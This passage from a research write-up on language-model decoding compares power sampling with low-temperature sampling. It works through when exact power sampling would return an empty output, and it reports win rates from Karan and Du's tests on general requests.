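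Changing a method's settings nearly always made the outputs more likely, but it lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it. No method reliably beat low-temperature sampling across the benchmarks, even when its best setting was chosen in hindsight. In majority votes among low-temperature samples, giving likelier answers more weight usually produced worse results than counting all answers equally.

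These findings agree with the power-sampling results. The largest gain comes from avoiding improbable tokens, which low-temperature sampling already does. Favouring likely complete outputs adds a few more points on MATH500, where correct answers tend to be more probable than wrong answers to the same problem. Elsewhere it does not reliably help, and with long reasoning traces it can lower scores.

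They are also compatible with the empty outputs that exact search finds for open-ended instructions, where many good answers share the probability. A mathematics problem usually has only one correct answer, and any reasoning that reaches it counts as correct.

A simple calculation shows how much sharpening it would take for the empty output to dominate. Suppose N good outputs are equally likely and have nearly all the probability, while the empty output has probability e. In the power distribution, the good outputs have a combined weight of N × (1/N)^α, and the empty output has a weight of e^α. The empty output therefore comes up more than half the time when

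N > (1/e)^(α/(α−1))

With LLaMA's typical e of 1 in 9,000, the threshold is 81 million good outputs for α = 2 and about 187,000 for α = 4. As α grows, the threshold approaches 9,000, the number of good outputs at which the empty output becomes the most likely one. A 100-token paragraph with a branching factor of only 1.2 has about 83 million effective paths, so exact sampling at α = 4 would almost always return an empty output.

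The practical samplers avoid this because they almost never propose the empty output. They draw proposals by low-temperature sampling, which makes an improbable first token far less likely. If the best first token has a probability of 0.5, a proposal at α = 4 starts with LLaMA's end token less than once in 10^14 attempts. For open-ended requests, a power sampler may therefore work well only because it stays far from its target distribution, much as beam search benefits from its search errors in translation.

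Karan and Du tested their method on 805 general requests, such as writing a film review. An automated judge compared the answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. They used a milder exponent of 2 for the proposals, which would still produce an empty output at most once in 20 million attempts under the same assumptions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 7.1% with ordinary sampling to 8.6% with their method. For Phi-3.5-mini, it rose from 14.8% to 17.7%, slightly below the 18.2% for low-temperature sampling.
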